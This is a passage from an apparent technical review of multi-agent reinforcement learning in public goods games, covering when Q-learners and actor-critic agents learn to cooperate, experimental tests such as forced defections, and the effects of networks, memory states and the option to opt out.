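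An extreme case shows how much the constant can matter. Five agents play the game with a multiplier of 3, no exploration, no discounting and all Q-values starting at zero. Each agent chooses at random until one action has a higher Q-value than the other. If two or more cooperate in the first round, everyone earns a positive reward and repeats the same action forever. A lone cooperator loses 0.4 and switches to defection. If nobody cooperates, the agents choose at random again. Averaged over many runs, 48% of the agents cooperate permanently. Adding 1 to every reward makes all the agents repeat their first action forever, and the average is 50%. Subtracting 3 from every reward makes all rewards negative, so each agent tries its other action in the second round.

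The experimenter can also force one agent to defect for a while and record what it earns. If the other agents' policies are frozen, so they no longer learn, a stateless agent in this game should earn 0.4 more per round by defecting than by cooperating. If its Q-values are higher for cooperation, they are wrong. The experimenter can then let the agent learn from the forced rounds and see whether it keeps defecting. Agents with memory need a more thorough test, because one forced defection may not be the best way to exploit the others. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) trained 1,024 pairs of pricing agents that remembered the last round's prices. A one-round price cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs. But the researchers also calculated each agent's best strategy against its frozen partner, and that strategy raised profits by 17.5% on average.

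Freezing every agent's learning and turning off exploration shows which action each agent prefers. Hu and colleagues' Q-learners, which should cooperate in about 27% of rounds once learning settles, would stop cooperating completely. Locked-in agents would keep cooperating, so a high cooperation rate after freezing does not show that the agents' Q-values are accurate. Freezing at several points during training shows whether the result depends on when training stops. *Spatial Pattern Formation from Multi-Agent Learning in Public Goods Dilemmas* (2026) does this at points ranging from 50 to 800 training episodes.

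If the agents have memory, the experimenter can also swap frozen agents between runs. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso measured prices on a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the price a monopolist would charge. Their agents averaged 0.67 with the partners they had trained with and 0.13 with partners from other runs, so the high prices depended on the particular pair. Swapping is uninformative for frozen stateless agents because they act the same way whoever their partners are.

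Another test is to stop the agents from changing their actions at the same time. Conjeaud and colleagues had two stateless learners choose simultaneously 100,000 times, and the agents repeatedly returned to cooperation together. When they made the agents update at separate random times, an agent that switched back to cooperation met a partner that was still defecting, and both ended up defecting most of the time. In a public goods simulation, the same test would let one randomly chosen agent revise its action each round while the others repeat theirs. If cooperation then collapses, it probably depended on the agents switching together.

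The results should include the outcome of every seed, or at least a histogram. An average of 50% could mean that every run had 50% cooperation, or that half the runs had full cooperation and half had none. The second pattern suggests that chance events early in training decided the outcome. With 20 seeds split this way, the standard error of the average is about 11 percentage points, and it takes 100 seeds to reduce it to 5.

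## Letting agents respond to what others did

Stateless agents whose learning has settled act the same way whatever happened in the last round, so a player who defects against them loses nothing later. Playing a thousand rounds with such agents gives no more reason to cooperate than playing one. Agents that observe the last round can reduce a defector's later rewards by cooperating only as long as the others do. A player who gives enough weight to future rewards may then earn more by cooperating.

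### When cooperation can last

The simplest strategy of this kind is to cooperate until someone defects and then defect forever. Game theorists call it grim trigger. If all N players use it, each earns r − 1 in every round. With a discount factor of γ, this stream of rewards is worth

(r − 1)/(1 − γ).

A player who defects while the others cooperate earns r(N − 1)/N once, and then 0 in every later round because nobody contributes again. Cooperating is at least as good if

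(r − 1)/(1 − γ) ≥ r(N − 1)/N,

which rearranges to

γ ≥ 1 − N(r − 1)/[r(N − 1)].

With five players and a multiplier of 3, the discount factor must be at least 1/6 to sustain cooperation. A defector gains 0.4 once but loses 2 in every later round, so even a very impatient player has enough reason to cooperate.

The argument requires that the game has no known last round. If players knew which round was last, they would have no reason to cooperate in it, whatever had happened before. Cooperation in the round before it would then go unrewarded, so they would have no reason to cooperate there either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

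Group size hardly affects the condition. With the multiplier fixed at 3, the minimum discount factor is 0.31 for 30 players and never exceeds 1/3, however large the group. With the per-capita return fixed at 0.6, it falls to about 0.02 for 30 players. A simulation with a discount factor of 0.9 satisfies the condition unless the multiplier is very close to 1.

### Why learners may still defect

Defecting in every state is also an equilibrium, whatever the discount factor. A player grouped with four permanent defectors loses 0.4 each time it contributes and gains nothing later. So when the condition for grim trigger holds, cooperation can last, but agents won't necessarily learn it.

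Early training favours defection. Barbosa (2019), in *Learning Dynamics in Populations of Actor-Critic Agents*, points out that an agent does best to defect when its opponents seem to act at random. Untrained agents act almost at random, so their next actions don't depend on what the agent has just done. An agent can't learn that the others will punish defection until they start doing so.

Grim trigger also works badly when agents explore. Suppose five ε-greedy agents with ε = 0.1 remember only the last round and prefer to cooperate only if all five cooperated in it. Each takes its preferred action 95% of the time, so a spell of full cooperation lasts about four rounds. Another spell starts only if all five cooperate through exploration in the same round, which happens about once in 3.2 million rounds.

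A group version of a strategy called win-stay, lose-shift recovers much faster. Each agent cooperates if everyone cooperated in the last round or if everyone defected. After a single defection, the whole group defects for one round and then returns to cooperation. The defector gains 0.4 in the round it defects but loses 2 in the next, so this strategy can sustain cooperation if the discount factor is at least 0.2.

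*On the Emergence of Cooperation* (2022) reports simulations covering nearly the whole range of games in which grim trigger could sustain cooperation. Defection still dominated in part of that range, and the boundary of that part depended on the discount factor, with a correction for how much the algorithms explored. Meylahn and Schafer (2026) study Q-learners that remember one round of a two-player prisoner's dilemma. Because these agents may keep changing strategy, Meylahn and Schafer measure the share of time the agents spend on cooperative strategies. They use the average movement of the Q-values to derive a boundary that predicts when defection will not dominate. Extensive simulations with ε-greedy agents supported this prediction.

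### Punishing one defector in a group

Withholding a contribution hurts the other cooperators too, and in a large group it may cost the defector too little to matter. Suppose one player always defects and m others stop contributing in response, while the rest continue. The defector then earns r(N − 1 − m)/N per round, compared with r − 1 if everyone cooperated. The punishment makes defection unprofitable only if

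m > N/r − 1.

In a group of five with a multiplier of 3, one punisher is enough to deter defection, because a defector earns 1.8 instead of the 2 it would earn by cooperating. With a multiplier of 2, the same group needs two punishers. A group of 30 with a multiplier of 3 needs ten. In a two-player game, one punisher is always enough.

Punishment also looks the same as free riding. Suppose five agents use a group version of tit-for-tat, in which each cooperates only if all four others did so in the last round. If one agent defects by mistake, the other four defect in the next round while the first cooperates again. Each of the four now sees three defectors, who were only punishing, and defects again. The first agent sees four defectors and defects too, so the whole group defects from then on. Two tit-for-tat players would instead take turns defecting after one mistake.

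### What the agents observe

An agent can respond only to differences that its state includes. These are the main choices for a group of five.

| What the agent observes about the last round | Number of states | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | Act the same way in every round |
| Its own action | 2 | Repeat or alternate its actions |
| Its own action and what most others did | 4 | Respond when enough others defect |
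| The number of cooperators | 6 | Respond to a single defection |
| Its own action and the number of cooperators | 10 | Also act differently after defecting itself |
| Every player's action | 32 | Recognize who defected |

Barbosa describes earlier two-player experiments in which a learner that remembered only its own last action cooperated with a fixed tit-for-tat player, because that action predicted what the other player would do next. Two of these learners playing each other always learned to defect. Learners that also remembered the other player's action could learn to cooperate.

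In a group of five, full cooperation cannot be an equilibrium at any discount factor if agents observe only whether a majority of the others cooperated. If one player defects, each cooperator still sees three of the other four cooperating, so its state does not change and it cannot respond. If ties count as cooperation, the same is true when two players defect.

*Reinforcement Learning and Collusion* proves that when firms choose how much to produce and observe only the last price, they can learn the competitive outcome of the one-round game. It also proves that firms that observe more have, under certain conditions, a positive probability of learning to collude instead.

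More detailed states take longer to learn because there are more of them, and the agent must try both actions in each one. The agent may also rarely visit the states that follow a defection, so its Q-values there can remain inaccurate long after cooperation has become stable.

### An experiment with different kinds of memory

*Emergence of Cooperation in N-Person Dilemmas through Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning*, by Barbosa, Costa and colleagues, compared four kinds of agent in a group of five with a multiplier of 2, where the gain from defecting is 0.6. The first kind observed nothing. The second observed its own last action and what most others did, with ties counting as cooperation. The third observed the number of cooperators, and the fourth observed that number and its own action. The discount factor was usually 0.9, well above the 0.375 needed for grim trigger to sustain cooperation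 in this game.

For each measurement, the researchers trained five separate groups for 20,000 rounds and took one agent from each. These five agents played 1,000 rounds together without learning, and the researchers recorded cooperation in the last 100. They repeated the procedure 1,000 times. Since the agents had not trained together, their cooperation did not depend on habits specific to one group.

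With ε-greedy exploration, agents that observed the majority cooperated 35% of the time at ε = 0.001 and less than 10% at ε = 0.01. Barbosa reports that cooperation passed 60% only at ε = 0.00001. Here ε is the probability of taking the less favoured action, so at 0.00001 an agent explores 0.2 times on average during training, and about four in five never explore. The high cooperation at this setting probably reflects chance events early in training, as it does in stateless groups that get stuck cooperating. Agents that observed the exact number of cooperators generally did worse than those that observed only the majority.

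The result changed when the researchers used an actor-critic method, in which the critic keeps Q-values and the actor keeps a probability of cooperating for each state. After each round, the critic subtracts its previous estimate from the sum of the reward and the discounted value of the next state and action. The actor then updates its probability with the Cross learning formula, using this difference in place of the reward. An action therefore becomes less likely if its result is worse than expected, even if the reward is positive.

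Actor-critic agents that observed both the number of cooperators and their own last action cooperated just over 80% of the time. The more detailed state had not helped under ε-greedy exploration, so the increase from 35% came from changing both the state and the learning method. The actor-critic agents changed their preferred strategy about 25 times during training, compared with about four times for the agents at 35%, so they had tried more alternatives.

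The table gives their average probability of cooperating after each outcome.

| Cooperators in the last round | If the agent cooperated | If the agent defected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | — | 58% |
| 1 | 18% | 6% |
| 2 | 24% | 2% |
| 3 | 61% | 2% |
| 4 | Almost 100% | 2% |
| 5 | 60% | — |

The stable pattern is four cooperators and one free rider, or 80% cooperation. Each cooperator earns 0.6 per round and the free rider earns 1.6. Full cooperation is unstable because each agent then has a 40% chance of defecting. If one of the four cooperators stops, cooperation usually collapses within a few rounds, and then all five agents are fairly likely to try cooperating again. If they choose independently with the probabilities in the table, they need about ten rounds on average to return from universal defection to four cooperators.

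Agents that observed only the number of cooperators divided into similar roles. After a round with four cooperators, they cooperated 78% of the time on average, with a standard deviation across agents of 40 percentage points. A spread this large means most of them almost always or almost never cooperated in that situation.

Barbosa and colleagues found less cooperation in larger groups for every kind of agent. But they kept the multiplier at 2, so the gain from defecting also rose, from 0.33 with three players to 0.8 with ten. Cooperation increased sharply with the multiplier, but contributing becomes the dominant action once the multiplier exceeds 5. Among agents that observed the majority, more exploration and higher learning rates reduced cooperation, while higher discount factors increased it. The lattice simulations in *Evolution of cooperation in the public goods game with Q-learning*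 show the same effects of the learning rate and discount factor.

Among agents that observed the majority, groups cooperated less when more agents learned tit-for-tat. Actor-critic training produced fewer tit-for-tat agents, more agents that always cooperated, and more that did the opposite of tit-for-tat, cooperating when most others defected and defecting when most cooperated. The researchers suggest that agents using this opposite strategy encouraged others to cooperate by contributing when few did, even though they later exploited that cooperation.

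### Whether the learned strategies are equilibria

Agents can cooperate conditionally without having learned the best response to one another. In *Algorithmic Learning in Local and Global Public Goods Games*, Herings, Michaelides and Seel (2026) tested whether agents had learned best responses, using three increasingly strict conditions. One-shot deviation optimality means an agent cannot gain from a single departure from its strategy. A Nash equilibrium means it also cannot gain by changing its strategy altogether. A subgame-perfect equilibrium requires this after every possible history, including those the agents would not normally produce, so an agent's punishments must be worth carrying out when the time comes.

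One study simulated Q-learners in two infinitely repeated games. An agent's reward depends on everyone's contributions in the global game, but only on its neighbours' contributions in the local game. The researchers worked out all the symmetric subgame-perfect equilibria for both games, given the cost of contributing, the discount factor and the probability that an agent acts by mistake. They also developed measures of how close any set of strategies comes to meeting each condition for such an equilibrium.

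Almost no simulations ended in a subgame-perfect equilibrium. A moderate share reached a Nash equilibrium in the global game. Many simulations failed even the weakest condition, especially in the local game. Subgame-perfect equilibria were probably rare because agents get little practice in situations that seldom occur, although these results alone do not establish the cause.

The agents still typically learned recognizable conditional cooperation, supported by moderate punishment. They coordinated on it more easily, and cooperated more, in the global game than in the local one. Earlier work on agents that learn by imitation had found more cooperation in the local game. The results from Herings and colleagues are evidence that Q-learners can respond to defection, but the agents' cooperation usually lacks the stability that repeated-game theory requires.

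### One player who makes cooperation the best reply

An experimenter can also program one agent's responses in advance. Li and Hao (2019), in *Cooperation Enforcement and Collusion Resistance in Repeated Public Goods Games*, looked for strategies that let a single player make full cooperation the most profitable outcome for each of the others. This player cooperates in the first round and continues as long as everyone else does. It must also respond to defection so that no other player can average r − 1 or more per round unless everyone cooperates. They use long-run average rewards, so their results involve no discount factor.

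These strategies exist only if the per-capita return r/N is above one half. The same condition makes one punisher enough to deter a permanent defector. The condition holds for five players with a multiplier of 3 but fails in the actor-critic experiment, where the per-capita return was 0.4.

Li and Hao derive limits on how forgiving the player can be. In the group of five with a multiplier of 3, suppose the player always stops cooperating after one of the others defects. When exactly three of the four others are cooperating, the player must then resume cooperating with a probability below one half, or a permanent defector could earn too much. The formulas don't limit how readily the player resumes after other outcomes. If the player instead keeps cooperating after half of all single defections, the limit of one half falls to one quarter.

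Grim trigger meets these conditions, and so does win-stay, lose-shift when r is also above 2N/(N + 1). Anyone reproducing the work should check the paper's definition of win-stay, lose-shift, because the formula does not match this bound. In the formula, a player resumes cooperating after it defected and everyone else cooperated, which in a two-player game is tit-for-tat. The bound fits a player that resumes cooperating after everyone defected.

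Li and Hao tested what they call win-stay, lose-shift in a three-player game with a multiplier of 2, where full cooperation earns each player 1. They first had one player use it against 100,000 randomly chosen pairs of opponent strategies, and neither opponent ever earned more than 1. They then ran three simulations of 20,000 rounds with opponents that learned by reinforcement and observed every player's last action.

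- With two players using the fixed strategy and one learner, the learner soon cooperated.
- With one player using it and two independent learners, cooperation collapsed.
- With one player announcing the strategy in advance and two learners acting as an alliance, all three cooperated.

The lone learner had an easy problem because the other players' strategies never changed. Each of the two independent learners, however, faced another agent that was still learning. Full cooperation was the best result either could achieve against the fixed strategy, but neither could reach it alone.

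The alliance's cooperation is weaker evidence that the strategy works, because two players who maximize their joint reward gain by contributing regardless of what the third player does. Each contribution of 1 returns 2/3 to each of them, or 4/3 in total. Li and Hao's proof that their strategies resist collusion (an agreement to defect together) has the same basis. When r/N is above one half, two or more players who defect together lose on average even if everyone else continues to cooperate.

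In *Learned Collusion*, Compte (2023) studies a smaller intervention. The agents still learn Q-values, but their designers can bias their policies toward some actions, such as cooperation. Compte looks for biases that form a stable equilibrium.

### Agents that respond without planning ahead

The agents in Benedikt Meylahn's all-or-nothing game use the past only to predict what others will do next. After each round it plays, an agent updates its estimate of how likely another agent is to contribute, moving it 30% of the way toward the share of the others who contributed in that round. In the next round, it takes the action with the higher expected reward for that round, without considering how its choice might influence the others later.

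Meylahn proved that on any connected network, these agents eventually all contribute forever or all defect forever. With the reward distribution used in the simulations, each agent contributes with a probability equal to its estimate. In a group of five, each round in which everyone defects reduces that estimate by 30%. If all the estimates are already low, contributions become unlikely so quickly that there is a positive chance nobody contributes again. Likewise, if all the estimates are close to 1, there is a positive chance that everyone contributes forever. From any other starting point, a run of suitable random rewards can bring the group to one of these extremes, so given unlimited time, it will eventually reach one and stay there.

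This can take a very long time. Meylahn placed 50 agents at random points in a square with sides of length 1, linked those closer together than a set distance, and had each agent play with those it was linked to. The table gives the outcomes of 500 runs for each linking distance, with up to 10 million rounds per run.

| Linking distance | All contribute | All defect | Still undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
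| 0.15 | 48% | 0% | 52% |
| 0.20 | 0% | 37% | 63% |
| 0.25 | 0% | 95% | 5% |
| 0.30 | 0% | 99% | 1% |

Longer linking distances created larger groups, which again favoured defection. In runs that had not reached an extreme, agents in sparse parts of the network had high estimates and contributed often, while those in dense parts had low estimates. This mixture could look stable for hundreds of thousands of rounds before the whole population moved to one extreme. All of Meylahn's runs on a circle, where every agent had the same number of neighbours, reached an extreme within the time limit.

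The proof depends on agents becoming certain. An agent that expects everyone to contribute always contributes, and one that expects nobody to contribute always defects. Agents with a fixed exploration rate would keep occasionally deviating, so neither full cooperation nor full defection could be permanent.

### Testing the response to a forced defection

When agents with memory cooperate, they may be using that memory to deter defection, or they may cooperate whatever the others do. The pattern of play can be misleading, since Banchio and Mantegazza's stateless agents go through cycles that look like punishment and forgiveness, even though they cannot retaliate without memory.

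A better public goods test can use the same approach as pricing research. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), Q-learning firms kept prices high by punishing a price cut for a limited time and then gradually returning to cooperation. The finding held with different numbers of firms.

1. Stop all learning and, if possible, turn off exploration. Let the group play until it settles into a regular pattern.
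2. Make two copies of the group in the same state. Force one agent to defect for one round in the first copy, then let it follow its own policy again. Leave the second copy alone.
3. In each later round, compare how many of the other agents cooperate in the two copies. Record how large the response is and how long the group takes to return to its usual pattern.
4. Add up the forced agent's rewards in each copy, discounting later ones. The difference shows whether one defection pays.
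5. Repeat this for every agent and every point in a repeating cycle. If the policies involve random choices, average over many repetitions.

Three simple policies produce very different results. The results in the table are for a group of five with a multiplier of 3, a discount factor of 0.9 and full cooperation before the forced defection.

| Policy of all five agents | Other agents cooperating in the next three rounds | Change in the defector's total reward |
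|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 4, 4, 4 | +0.4 |
| Cooperate after full cooperation or full defection | 0, 4, 4 | −1.4 |
| Cooperate only after full cooperation | 0, 0, 0 | −17.6 |

Before the test, all three groups have a cooperation rate of 100%. Only the last two sustain it by responding to defection.

The experimenter should also calculate each agent's best reply to the others' frozen policies, as Lopes de Moraes and De Losso did, in case an agent could earn more by deviating for longer. With the other policies fixed, the agent faces an ordinary decision problem. To solve it, the experimenter can repeatedly update the values of cooperating and defecting after each of the 32 possible outcomes of the previous round until the values stop changing, then choose the better action for each outcome.

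This calculation may give the agent more information than it had during training. If the agent observed only its own action and the number of cooperators, it had ten states and therefore 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible deterministic policies, few enough for a computer to try them all. The agent has no profitable deviation of this kind if none of these policies earns more than the learned one, starting from the group's usual pattern of play. Repeating the calculation from each of the 32 outcomes also checks whether carrying out its punishments is in the agent's interest.

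Forcing a defection has no effect on an agent already defecting. In a group with four cooperators and one free rider, the experimenter should therefore force each cooperator to defect in turn, and separately force the free rider to cooperate. In the actor-critic groups, the average probabilities imply that one forced defection by a cooperator would disrupt cooperation for about 13 rounds. Forcing the free rider to cooperate would disrupt it for about 10 rounds, because these agents often defect after everyone has cooperated.

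## Placing agents on networks and letting them leave the game

Most of the agents described so far played in one fixed group or in groups drawn at random. On a network, each agent plays with its neighbours, who also play with neighbours of their own, so the groups overlap. Many studies use a square lattice whose opposite edges are joined, so that every agent forms a group of five with its four nearest neighbours. Martin Nowak and Robert May showed in 1992 that cooperators can survive on a lattice when agents imitate one another, and later researchers have asked whether cooperators also survive when agents learn from their own rewards.

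### How clusters protect cooperators

In a single group, imitators copy the defectors, who always earn more. On a lattice, a cooperator and a neighbouring defector are at the centres of different groups. Suppose that cooperators fill one side of a straight border, defectors fill the other, the multiplier is 3, and each agent's payoff comes from the group centred on it. A cooperator at the border has three cooperating neighbours and earns 1.4, while the defector opposite has one and earns 0.6. If the defector copies the cooperator, the cluster of cooperators grows.

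But a lone defector inside a cluster of cooperators earns 2.4 while its neighbours earn 1.4, so they tend to copy it. In the simulations in Szabó and Hauert's *Phase transitions and volunteering in spatial public goods games*, agents usually copied neighbours who earned more but sometimes made mistakes. Cooperators survived only when the multiplier was above about 4.53. Just above that value they lived in small colonies that drifted, merged and split.

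An accurate learner has no such reason to cooperate in a cluster, because it compares the payoffs of its own two actions. The cooperator at the border would earn 1.8 by defecting, a gain of 0.4, and this gain is the same everywhere on the lattice. A network can therefore help accurate learners cooperate only if an agent's choice affects what its neighbours do later.

Agents with less accurate learning rules can behave differently. *How evolution affects network reciprocity in Prisoner's Dilemma* (Cimini and Sánchez, 2014) compared many rules on lattices, random networks and real communication networks. The network affected cooperation only when agents compared their payoffs with their neighbours'. It made no difference to cooperation among reinforcement learners, which repeated an action more often if its payoff exceeded an aspiration level and less often if it fell short.

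Ezaki and Masuda (2017), in *Reinforcement learning account of network reciprocity*, found conditions in which a network does help learners of this kind cooperate. They placed 100 agents on a ring and either kept their positions fixed or reshuffled them after every round. Each cooperator paid a cost to benefit its neighbours. When each agent had two neighbours, fixed positions raised cooperation if the benefit was six times the cost, but not if the benefit was only twice the cost. Suppose the cost and the aspiration level are both 1, and a cooperator has one cooperating neighbour. With the larger benefit it earns an average of 2, which is above its aspiration level and so reinforces cooperation. With the smaller benefit it earns 0, which is below that level and discourages cooperation.

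The advantage of fixed positions shrank as the number of neighbours grew. This may explain why Cimini and Sánchez found no effect. Agents on their artificial networks had about ten neighbours, and in one of their two main examples the benefit was three times the cost. Ezaki and Masuda's agents began by intending to cooperate 80% of the time, and the main comparisons cover only the first 25 rounds. These results show that a network can slow the decline of cooperation, but not that it can sustain cooperation.

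### Q-learners on a lattice

*Evolution of cooperation in the public goods game with Q-learning* reports simulations of 10,000 agents on a 100 × 100 lattice. In every round, each agent started a game with its four neighbours and learned only from the reward in that game. It observed one of three states, depending on whether more of its neighbours had cooperated in the last round, more had defected, or the numbers were equal. The learning rate was 0.1, the discount factor 0.9 and the exploration rate 0.01.

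Cooperation appeared among the Q-learners above a multiplier of about 3.29, compared with 4.59 among imitators on the same lattice. The imitators' threshold rose to about 4.80 when they all updated at once, as the Q-learners did.

The researchers explain the lower threshold by following the Q-values. The agents start by acting at random, and cooperation falls because defectors earn more. Most agents are soon in the state where most of their neighbours defect, which covers having either three or all four neighbours defecting. At a multiplier of 3.32, an agent whose four neighbours all defect loses 0.34 by cooperating and earns 0 by defecting. If one neighbour cooperates, the agent earns 0.33 by cooperating and 0.66 by defecting.

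Defecting in the second situation earns a higher immediate reward, but it tends to return the whole neighbourhood to defection. Cooperating may lead to a round with two cooperating neighbours and higher rewards, so an agent that gives enough weight to future rewards can come to prefer it. In a typical agent, defection had the higher Q-value most of the time, but cooperation occasionally overtook it, more often at a multiplier of 3.4 than at 3.32.

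The share of cooperators fell from one half and levelled off, with cooperators scattered evenly across the lattice rather than in visible clusters. Among imitators, cooperation often falls at first and then recovers as clusters grow. At a multiplier of 3.32, the Q-learners cooperated only when they had a low learning rate and a high discount factor.

### Separating the network from the state

The difference between 4.59 and 3.29 doesn't show what the lattice contributes, because the Q-learners also differed from the imitators in using another learning rule, observing their neighbours' last actions and taking future rewards into account. They needed a high discount factor to cooperate, which suggests that they cooperated because their neighbours might respond. Being in a cluster would raise an agent's immediate reward whatever its discount factor.

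Three further simulations would help to separate these explanations. They should use the same payoffs and learning settings, with a multiplier somewhat above 3.29.

| Simulation | Same partners every round? | Observe partners' last actions? | What it would mean if cooperation still appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lattice, no state | Yes | No | Agents don't need to observe their neighbours |
| Separate groups of five, same three states | Yes | Yes | Repeated play is enough without a network |
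| Lattice reshuffled every round, same three states | No | Yes | Neither clusters nor responses from lasting neighbours can explain it |

If cooperation appeared only in the separate groups, the state and repeated play would be its main causes. If it survived on the lattice without a state, an experimenter would still have to rule out inaccurate Q-values as the cause. Reshuffling alone is not enough to identify the cause, because it breaks up clusters and prevents agents from responding to the same neighbours again.

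Measuring clusters is also better than looking for them in pictures. Ezaki and Masuda subtracted the probability that a defector's neighbour cooperates from the probability that a cooperator's neighbour does. The difference was about zero on the reshuffled ring and tended to be positive where fixed positions helped.

Other work suggests that the lattice matters in some cases. Zheng and colleagues describe a prisoner's dilemma study in which a spatial benefit appeared among reinforcement learners only if they both played and learned within overlapping neighbourhoods. Leung, Hu and Leung (2022) found in *Modelling the Dynamics of Multi-Agent Q-Learning* that limiting interactions and information can qualitatively change the outcome for a population of Q-learners.

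### Taking turns to contribute

In *Cooperation in Public Goods Games*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave agents more information. They used the same overlapping groups of five, which they describe as a hypergraph, a network whose links can join more than two agents. Each agent observed its own last action and how many others had contributed, which gives ten states. It could act differently in each of its five groups, but it had a single table of Q-values, which it updated only from the group centred on itself.

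Cooperation rose sharply at a per-capita return of about 0.534 (a multiplier of 2.67), where it first appeared, and again at about 0.803. For imitators, the threshold was about 0.96. Li and colleagues call both transitions abrupt, but their analysis indicates that cooperation rises continuously from zero at the first.

Near the first transition, cooperation takes the form of turn-taking. An agent free-rides while one other member contributes, then contributes alone while that member free-rides. It earns r/N − 1 in the rounds when it contributes and r/N in the others. An agent about to take its turn compares this sequence with permanent defection, which earns 0 if nobody else contributes. Ignoring exploration, taking its turn is worthwhile if

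(r/N − 1) + γ(r/N) > 0,

or r/N > 1/(1 + γ).

With a discount factor of 0.9, the threshold is 0.526. Li and colleagues' formula, which includes exploration, gives 0.531, close to the simulations. It also matched simulations with other discount factors and exploration rates. The formula has no term for the lattice, so a separate group of five with the same ten states should have nearly the same threshold. This is the best evidence that cooperation can begin without a network.

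The lattice does affect what happens afterwards. Between the two transitions, frequent contributors alternated with frequent free riders like the squares of a chessboard. At a per-capita return of 0.72, agents whose own group had more cooperation than the surrounding groups contributed to it in 36% of rounds, compared with 58% for agents whose group had less. The chessboard pattern was visible only in averages over many rounds.

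A chessboard pattern of contributors and free riders cannot join up at the edges of a lattice with an odd number of agents on each side. Small odd-sized lattices had less cooperation than even-sized ones between the two transitions and more above the second. Li and colleagues used this reversal to locate the second transition. Changing the lattice by one row and column changed how much agents cooperated, so the network clearly influenced them, but it did so by placing contributors next to free riders rather than by grouping contributors together.

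### How many neighbours to have

*Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning* (Ku, Ou and colleagues, 2026) varied the number of neighbours from 1 to 12 in a prisoner's dilemma on a 50 × 50 lattice. Each agent observed how many neighbours had cooperated and received its average payoff from playing with them. Cooperation was highest with three neighbours. It also used scale-free networks, in which most agents have few neighbours and a few hubs have many. In these networks, cooperation was highest among agents with four neighbours, and the hubs almost never cooperated.

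Imitation produces the reverse pattern. A hub tends to earn more in total because it plays more games, so its neighbours copy it and it rarely copies them. If the hub cooperates, a stable group of cooperators can form around it. When agents learn from their own rewards instead, the hub loses this benefit because its neighbours don't copy it.

Ku and colleagues attribute the peak to how much information an agent can use. With one neighbour, agents defected persistently and cooperated only when exploring. With three, spells of cooperation lasted about six rounds and spells of defection about 15. With 12, agents cooperated for only one round at a time and changed their action far more often than exploration alone would explain. They rarely encountered the more cooperative states, so they had little chance to learn what to do in them. Raising the learning rate increased cooperation in large neighbourhoods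 and reduced it in small ones, which supports this explanation.

Adding neighbours also weakens an agent's influence. With 12 neighbours, its defection changes only one of the 12 actions that each neighbour observes. An experimenter could separate this effect from that of having more states by keeping 12 neighbours but giving the agents three coarse states, as in the lattice study above. If cooperation recovered, the large number of states would be the likely cause of its decline.

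Ku and colleagues also built a model that ignores positions on the lattice, and it reproduced the rise and fall of cooperation. Because the model used preferences measured in the lattice simulations, it shows that those preferences can produce the pattern without clusters, but not that agents would learn them without a lattice. As in the public goods simulations, cooperation required patience, and it was negligible at discount factors of 0.7 or lower.

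### The option to leave

In the optional version of the game, a player can become a loner, who stays out and receives a small fixed income. The remaining players divide the pool among themselves. If S players take part, the gain from defecting is

1 − r/S.

With a multiplier of 3, a player loses 0.4 for each unit contributed in a group of five, breaks even in a group of three and gains 0.5 in a group of two. Cooperation therefore becomes the better action when enough players leave. *Cyclic dominance in evolutionary games* (2014) gives this reduction in group size as the reason voluntary participation helps cooperators.

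The option to leave also creates a cycle. Suppose that loners earn 1. When everyone in a group of five cooperates, each earns 2, but a player who defected while the other four cooperated would earn 2.4. As defectors take over, their payoff falls toward 0 and leaving becomes more attractive. Once most players have left, two who take part and cooperate earn 2 each, so cooperation can return.

Szabó and Hauert simulated this game with imitators on a lattice. When the multiplier was below 2, everyone became a loner, because even full cooperation yielded a lower payoff than staying out. Between 2 and about 4.60, all three types survived and replaced one another in waves that moved across the lattice. Above that, cooperators could resist defectors without the loners' help, and loners died out.

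The Q-learners on the 100 × 100 lattice began to cooperate at about 2.02 when they could opt out, far below their threshold of 3.29 in the compulsory game but almost the same as the imitators' threshold of 2. The lower threshold was mostly due to the option to leave, and Q-learning had no clear advantage over imitation in this version.

The payoff for contributing alone may also have helped cooperation to start. In Szabó and Hauert's game, a player who takes part alone receives the loner's income. In the Q-learning version, an agent that contributes alone gets back its whole multiplied contribution and earns r − 1. This exceeds the loner's income of 1 whenever r is above 2, so an agent surrounded by loners could then earn more by contributing than by opting out. Rerunning the simulation with Szabó and Hauert's rule would show how much this matters.

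At a multiplier of 2.11, loners spread first and defectors almost disappeared. After about 10,000 rounds, cooperators began to spread among the loners, until each made up roughly half the population. No travelling waves formed. The order of individual agents' Q-values kept changing, but the shares of the three actions stayed fairly steady.

Raising the multiplier from 2.13 to 2.50 unexpectedly reduced cooperation. The share of loners stayed near one half while defectors became more common. The researchers suggest that agents wavered between defecting and leaving, which made their neighbours' future rewards harder to predict. More patience usually increased cooperation, but in this range cooperation was highest at an intermediate discount factor. Researchers who test only a few multipliers could easily miss this dip.

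### When the population keeps cycling

In a large, unstructured population of imitators, the shares of cooperators, defectors and loners can circle a fixed point indefinitely, as *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (2008) explains. Bladon and Galla (2011), in *Learning to play public good games*, studied whether the same cycles occur among learning agents. Their agents kept a score for each of the three actions and chose actions with higher scores more often. After observing the others, an agent updated all three scores with what each action would have earned, so it had more information than an independent learner.

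Old scores faded at a rate that Bladon and Galla call memory loss. They first removed chance by letting agents play an unlimited number of rounds between updates. For three players who started with the same probabilities, with an inverse temperature of 0.1, the outcome depended on how much of each score faded at every update:

- At 0.001, the probabilities spiralled into a fixed point.
- At 0.0001, they settled into a repeating cycle.
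- At 0.0000001, the cycle became extreme, with the players almost all contributing, then almost all defecting, then almost all staying out.

Forgetting pulls the three probabilities back toward one third each, which damps the cycle. When agents forget very little, their accumulated scores take a long time to reverse, so they keep choosing an action well after it has stopped being the best.

Chance also affects agents that update after a limited number of rounds. At a memory loss of 0.005, the calculation that leaves out chance predicts that the probabilities will settle, but in simulations they kept oscillating around the predicted values. Each random run of choices pushed the agents away from those values, and they spiralled back until the next run. The oscillations were smaller in larger groups.

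An average over many runs can hide such cycles, because some runs are at a peak of cooperation while others are at a low. The experimenter should plot single runs and measure cooperation over several complete cycles. Varying the number of rounds between updates can also help identify the cause, because oscillations due to chance shrink as this number grows, while those due to the learning rule remain.

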